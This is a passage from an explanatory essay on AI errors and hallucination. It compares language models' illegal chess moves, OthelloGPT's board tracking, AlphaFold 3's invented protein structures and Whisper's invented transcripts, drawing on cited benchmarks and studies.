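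The contrast also depends on the difficulty of the task. Master played people much weaker than itself. Against an equally strong copy of itself, a Go program wins about half its games, so it too succeeds only sometimes. Developers usually test agents on tasks near the limit of their ability, since they learn little from a benchmark that every model passes. Agents can be reliable on easier tasks. GPT-5, for example, solved a third of METR's tasks on every attempt.

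A game of Go is also more forgiving than many tasks. A program can waste points and still win, while an agent that refunds a customer the wrong amount has failed. But an agent can stop and ask for help. Pan and colleagues would count that as reliable behavior when the agent can't support a conclusion, though a pass-or-fail benchmark may record it as a failure.

By late 2026, agents could do tasks many times longer than they could when Antonoglou spoke, but they were still not dependable workers. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. That result alone doesn't show whether the models lacked the necessary abilities or used them unreliably.

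A fairer comparison with Go would use hard positions instead of whole games. Researchers could run a Go program several times on each position and an agent several times on each task, choosing positions and tasks so that both systems had the same average success rate. If the program always solved the same positions while the agent's successes changed from run to run, Antonoglou would be right about reliability.

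## Comparisons that change one factor at a time

Go programs and chatbots differ in their task, their training and the form of their output, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Other comparisons involve fewer differences. Language models and specialized programs both play chess. Two versions of the protein program AlphaFold do the same job by different methods. Speech recognizers write text token by token, as chatbots do, but for a different task. None of these comparisons is a controlled experiment, but each makes some explanations less likely.

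### Language models at the chessboard

A chess program like Leela Chess Zero never makes an illegal move, because its software works out the legal moves and the network only chooses among them. A language model writes its move as text, so it can send a bishop through a pawn or move a piece it has already lost. An illegal move usually means the model has lost track of the board or misapplied a rule.

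In December 2025, Demis Hassabis said on Google DeepMind's podcast that language models "can't really play decent games of chess yet", which he found surprising. Earlier results support him. *Can a Large Language Model play chess?* describes a 2024 experiment in which models each played 30 games against a bot that picks legal moves at random. The models could ask for the board and a list of legal moves, but none won a game.

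Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, ran a larger version of this experiment. Reasoning models won 45.4% of their games against the random bot, and models without reasoning won 0.7%. A model forfeited the game if it failed three times in a row to choose a valid action or used up ten conversation turns without moving. Models without reasoning lost 71.9% of their games this way, compared with 24.4% for reasoning models. These averages leave out more than ten models that scored nothing. Against a chess engine, OpenAI's o3 at its low reasoning setting reached a rating of about 758, only slightly above the average player on Chess.com.

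The best models have improved a great deal since then. chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, an enthusiast's website, estimates ratings from games against other models and against engines of known strength. On its scale, a bot that moves at random is rated 400, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%. By November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon was rated 2243 at its medium reasoning setting, and 0.2% of its first attempts at a move were illegal. At their high settings, GPT-6 Astra was rated 1996, with 0.5% of first attempts illegal, and Claude Fable 5.2 was rated 1867, with 1.8% illegal.

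The site estimates that Gemini 4 Carbon's rating corresponds to about 2130 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation. That is the level of a strong club player, so Hassabis's remark no longer holds for the best models. It was already doubtful for his own company's newest model at the time, Gemini 3 Pro. Google released it a month before he spoke, and it is rated 1963 at its high setting, though only 623 at medium. In February 2026, Hassabis still wrote that all models played at a weak amateur level, according to Blockchain News' *Latest Gemini 3 Models Achieve Top Chess Leaderboard Rankings*.

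Models have improved similarly at chess puzzles. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) consists of 100 new positions, each with a single best move. When Epoch introduced the test in December 2025, the best model solved fewer than 40% of the puzzles. The top score has since reached 79%, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* page. Epoch also gave a sample of the puzzles to five people rated 1700 to 2400, and the best two solved 75%. Their sample was slightly harder than the full set.

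The ratings are rough. Gemini 4 Carbon had played only 13 games at its medium setting, and the 95% confidence interval for its rating runs from 2038 to 2449. The site's owner also expects language models to do worse against people, who are better than engines at finding and exploiting systematic weaknesses. Models do worse on other benchmarks. *chessbench-llm-failures* (2026) cites one on which even the best model loses up to 8.5% of its games by making an illegal move, and weaker leading models lose up to about a third that way.

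Readers can use the same website to compare models with reasoning switched on and off. On every turn, chessbenchllm gives the model the moves so far and the position in two written forms. After an illegal move, the model gets one more try, and a second illegal move loses the game.

| Model and reasoning setting | Illegal first attempts, reasoning off | Illegal first attempts, reasoning on | Rating, off | Rating, on |
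|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium) | 8.8% | 0.0% | 220 | 1085 |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 3.9% | 0.3% | 487 | 1430 |
| GPT-5.2 (high) | 2.5% | 0.3% | 645 | 1072 |
| GPT-5.5 (extra high) | 6.9% | 3.2% | 103 | 501 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (high) | 9.9% | 3.8% | 175 | 1010 |

Small differences in these rates matter over a whole game. If errors are independent, a model with a rate of 3.9% has about an 80% chance of attempting at least one illegal move over 40 moves, compared with about 11% for a model with a rate of 0.3%.

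Each row compares a model with itself, so what it learned in training is the same in both columns. The drop in errors therefore supports the view that models make mistakes when they answer without enough checking. But reasoning may also help a model find a better move in the first place, rather than catch a bad one. More reasoning doesn't always help. GPT-5.5 did slightly better at its low setting, with a rating of 523 and 2.0% illegal attempts, than at extra high.

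*ChessArena* (2025) found that several models made illegal moves more than 5% of the time even when the prompt listed the legal moves. The idea that models guess because guessing is rewarded explains little here, since an illegal move is the worst possible answer and a model could avoid it by copying any move from the list.

### Writing the state of the game down

If models make illegal moves because they lose track of the board, showing them the board should help. Kolasani and colleagues tested this with two small reasoning models, which normally had to ask to see the board. The score in the table is the share of games won plus half the share drawn. FEN is a standard notation that lists the pieces row by row in one line of text.

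| What the model received | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Board and legal moves on request | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Board in every prompt | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Board in FEN instead of a drawing | 63.3% | 95.0% |
| Board and legal moves in every prompt | 71.7% | 96.7% |
| No legal moves available | 36.7% | 86.7% |

Changing how the board was written made a large difference for o4-mini, although both formats contain the same position. This suggests that the model has trouble reading the board rather than a gap in its knowledge of chess. Grok 3 Mini hardly benefited from the change, and the two models reacted in opposite ways when they could no longer ask for legal moves. Each result comes from only 30 games, so some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance.

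*Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2023) describes an older experiment that changed what a model could remember while keeping the model and the game the same. Teams of three GPT-4 agents searched rooms and defused bombs in a text game. The agents remembered only the last two rounds and sometimes acted on false beliefs about the game. When the researchers had them keep a written record of what they knew about rooms and bombs, the share of valid actions rose from 71.8% to 86.1%, and the teams finished in about 12 rounds instead of 28. The experiment used only three trials per setup.

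Memory still matters for much stronger models. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules the player must discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations. Testing only the first setup could have led people to think the model lacked abilities it had.

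These results best fit a version of the third view, in which a model makes errors because it isn't continually given the facts of the situation. A Go program never has this problem, because its software gives it the exact board position before every move.

But correct information about the game isn't always enough to play well. In *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to write programs that play simple browser games such as Snake and Tetris. Even when the researchers' software gave each program the true state of the game, the programs averaged only 0.335 out of 1 for strategy. Losing track of the game can't explain this result, although writing a program that plays on its own is a different task from choosing one move at a time.

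### Transformers that learn only from game records

A chatbot learns chess from a tiny part of its training text and then goes through post-training that has little to do with chess. Researchers can remove both complications by training a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, only on records of games.

The best-known example is OthelloGPT. In Othello, players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip lines of the opponent's discs to their own color. Kenneth Li and others trained the network in 2023 on sequences of moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. It still made legal moves more than 99% of the time, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). Simple probes could read the board's contents from its activations. When researchers changed the activations to represent a different board, the network's moves changed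 too, so it uses this information.

The result doesn't depend on one particular network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, ranging from the older GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on Othello games. They recovered the board layout from the models' learned features with up to 99% accuracy.

A transformer can therefore learn to keep track of a board from text alone, without written reasoning or a program that supplies the position. The website's results for an older commercial model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, suggest the same. OpenAI released this model in 2023 to complete text rather than to chat. Without reasoning, only 0.4% of its first attempts were illegal, and it had a rating of 1643. The chat model GPT-3.5 Turbo made illegal attempts more than half the time. The two models may have differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't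 prove that training for chat damaged the ability, but it shows that a small chess vocabulary and a lack of reasoning can't explain every illegal move.

A network can still do well in ordinary games and fail in unusual ones. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained networks on 10 million human chess games to output the full position after each move, including all 64 squares and details such as whether a player may still castle. They tested the networks on new human games and on games in which both sides played random legal moves, and counted a position as wrong if it contained any mistake.

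The largest transformer got 99.96% of positions in human games exactly right, but only 72.93% in random games. It tracked 99.6% of the human games correctly from beginning to end, and 4.9% of the random ones. Every kind of move in the random games had appeared in training, but the order of the moves and the positions they led to were new.

Part of this drop comes from length, because random games averaged 328 moves, counting both sides, and human games averaged 69. Walker and Lyons therefore cut random games to the lengths of the human ones. The largest Gated DeltaNet, another type of network, got 0.04% of positions wrong in human games and 1.29% wrong in the shortened random games, about 30 times as many.

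These errors favor the first view. The networks never had human raters or an option to decline, and they made more mistakes where they had little experience. As with KataGo and the cyclic groups, a method that works in familiar positions did not fully carry over to unfamiliar ones governed by the same rules. Walker and Lyons counted wrong positions but did not report how confident the networks were in them, so some of these errors may not have been confident.

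Another comparison in the experiment keeps the training games the same and changes only the network. With about 8 million parameters, the transformer got 74.4% of positions in human games right, while Gated DeltaNet got 99.1%. Gated DeltaNet updates a running summary after each move, which suits a task where each move changes the previous position. Switching to this better-suited network removed almost all of the errors without more training games.

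### Two versions of AlphaFold

AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks, called residues. AlphaFold 2 calculates a single set of coordinates for the protein's atoms. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, generates the coordinates by starting from random positions and removing the noise step by step until a plausible structure remains, so different random starts can lead to different structures.

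The new method introduced a kind of error in intrinsically disordered regions, the parts of a protein that have no stable shape. These regions change shape with their surroundings and tend to stay stretched out. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) explains that a generative model may invent a neat, compact structure there. Biologists also call this hallucination, though it involves no statement and no language model.

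A simplified example shows why the method matters. Suppose that an atom is at position +1 half of the time and at −1 the other half. A program that minimizes its average squared error will return 0, and that error will be 1. A program that generates a sample will return +1 or −1, which looks like a real measurement but has an average squared error of 2 when compared with a new one. AlphaFold 2 doesn't minimize exactly this error, but it also tends to give vague answers for disordered regions, which it predicts as long, loose loops.

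A language model that samples a birthday resembles AlphaFold 3. It can't write the average of all dates, so it writes one definite date that looks as plausible as the true one. This fits the pretraining argument of Kalai and colleagues. Their grading argument doesn't apply to AlphaFold 3, which has to place every atom and can't decline.

AlphaFold 3's training data probably increased its tendency to invent structure in disordered regions. Most experimentally determined structures show the stable parts of proteins, since disordered parts rarely leave a clear signal. To correct this, the developers added structures predicted by AlphaFold-Multimer, an earlier program based on AlphaFold 2 that predicts disordered regions as extended loops. They reported that AlphaFold 3 learned to do the same and invented much less structure.

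This fix's success supports the view that the errors came from gaps in the training data, although the added examples came from an older program and contained no new measurements. They mainly taught AlphaFold 3 to show when a region has no fixed shape, much as examples of "I don't know" can teach a language model to abstain.

AlphaFold also gives each residue a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how closely the predicted structure around that residue would match an experiment. It learns to produce this score from proteins whose structures are known. According to its developers, AlphaFold 3 usually gives very low scores to the regions where it invents structure. Those errors are therefore not confident ones, because the low score marks the structure as unreliable even though it looks definite when drawn.

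KataGo's win estimate doesn't provide this kind of warning about cyclic groups, and Hassabis wants it for Gemini. In the podcast, he said that his company had solved the problem for AlphaFold, though in a much more limited setting. Developers could train the score on measured structures, but many of the questions people ask a chatbot have no equivalent data.

AlphaFold 3's confidence scores (pLDDT) don't eliminate hallucinations. Gopalan and Narayanan (2025), in *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins*, compared the model's output for 72 proteins with experimental records of which regions are disordered. The output didn't match the records for 32% of residues. The researchers count 22% of residues as hallucinations and attribute the other 10% to context, since AlphaFold 3 seems to assume conditions that make a region stable. They recommend better measures of hallucination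 than pLDDT alone.

Their 22% counts both invented structure and stable regions that AlphaFold 3 treated as disordered. It covers only AlphaFold 3, so it doesn't measure how much the change of method contributed. The two versions also differ in other ways, since AlphaFold 3 has a redesigned network and predicts how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules.

### Invented text in speech recognition

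Whisper is a speech recognition program that OpenAI released in 2022. One part of its network processes the sound, and another writes a transcript token by token, as a language model does. OpenAI trained it to predict the transcripts that accompany recordings, without a later stage in which people rated its answers. Whisper can also leave the transcript empty, which is correct when nobody is speaking.

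Even so, Allison Koenecke and others reported in 2024 that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained things nobody had said. About 38% of these included harmful or misleading statements. The errors were more common in recordings with long pauses or little vocal activity, according to a summary in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026).

Later researchers removed the speech altogether. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) reports that Whisper wrote text in 40.3% of 301,317 runs on sounds such as noises and music. Two thirds of these outputs came from a set of 1,270 phrases, and each of the others appeared only once. In about 9% of cases, Whisper got stuck repeating itself.

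The 40.3% figure somewhat overstates the problem because it counts any words as an error, and Whisper's typical outputs include notes about applause and imitations of animal sounds. If a dog barks and Whisper writes "woof", that counts as an error even though Whisper did not make up the sound.

Other common outputs look like subtitles, probably because subtitles on the internet often contain text while nobody is speaking, such as credits or thanks to the viewers. When the researchers cut the sounds short or joined them into long recordings, Whisper invented text more often, and it mostly produced the most common phrases rather than the text it had written for the original sound. These phrases seem to be Whisper's default when the sound contains little information, much like a language model's invented birthdays.

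This supports the first view, although some of Whisper's training examples were probably misleading rather than missing. The result also shows that a system can invent text without chatbot training or human raters who prefer confident answers, though both could still make this kind of error more common in chatbots.

The usual way of grading transcripts does reward some guesses. Researchers measure the word error rate, which is

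(S + D + I) / N,

where S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of added words and N the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose there is a chance q that somebody spoke a word at a certain moment, and that Whisper's best guess is right with probability c if they did. Writing nothing then costs q errors on average, while writing the guess costs 1 − qc. The guess is better if q(1 + c) is greater than 1. With c at 0.5, guessing pays whenever the chance that somebody spoke is above two thirds.

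The word error rate therefore encourages guesses about mumbled words but penalizes text during a clear silence. If a recording contains no speech, N, the number of words in the reference transcript, is zero and the error rate is undefined, so an ordinary test can't include such recordings. Developers could easily have missed text invented during silence without rewarding it. Whisper's training also didn't use the word error rate directly, since it minimized −log p for the transcripts it learned from.

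A separate program that detects speech and discards the rest of the recording would help. But the fault lies partly in how Whisper generates text. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) switched off the attention heads in the text-generating part of the network one at a time and measured how often Whisper still produced text for city noises. The paper then adjusted the heads that contributed most, which reduced the invented text.

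Whisper differs from current chatbots in more than its lack of chat training. It is much smaller, it learned from transcripts instead of general text, and it always has the recording its answers depend on. Because that recording contains everything Whisper needs to give the right answer, its errors on silent recordings are more like a chatbot making mistakes about a document in the prompt than a chatbot inventing someone's birthday.
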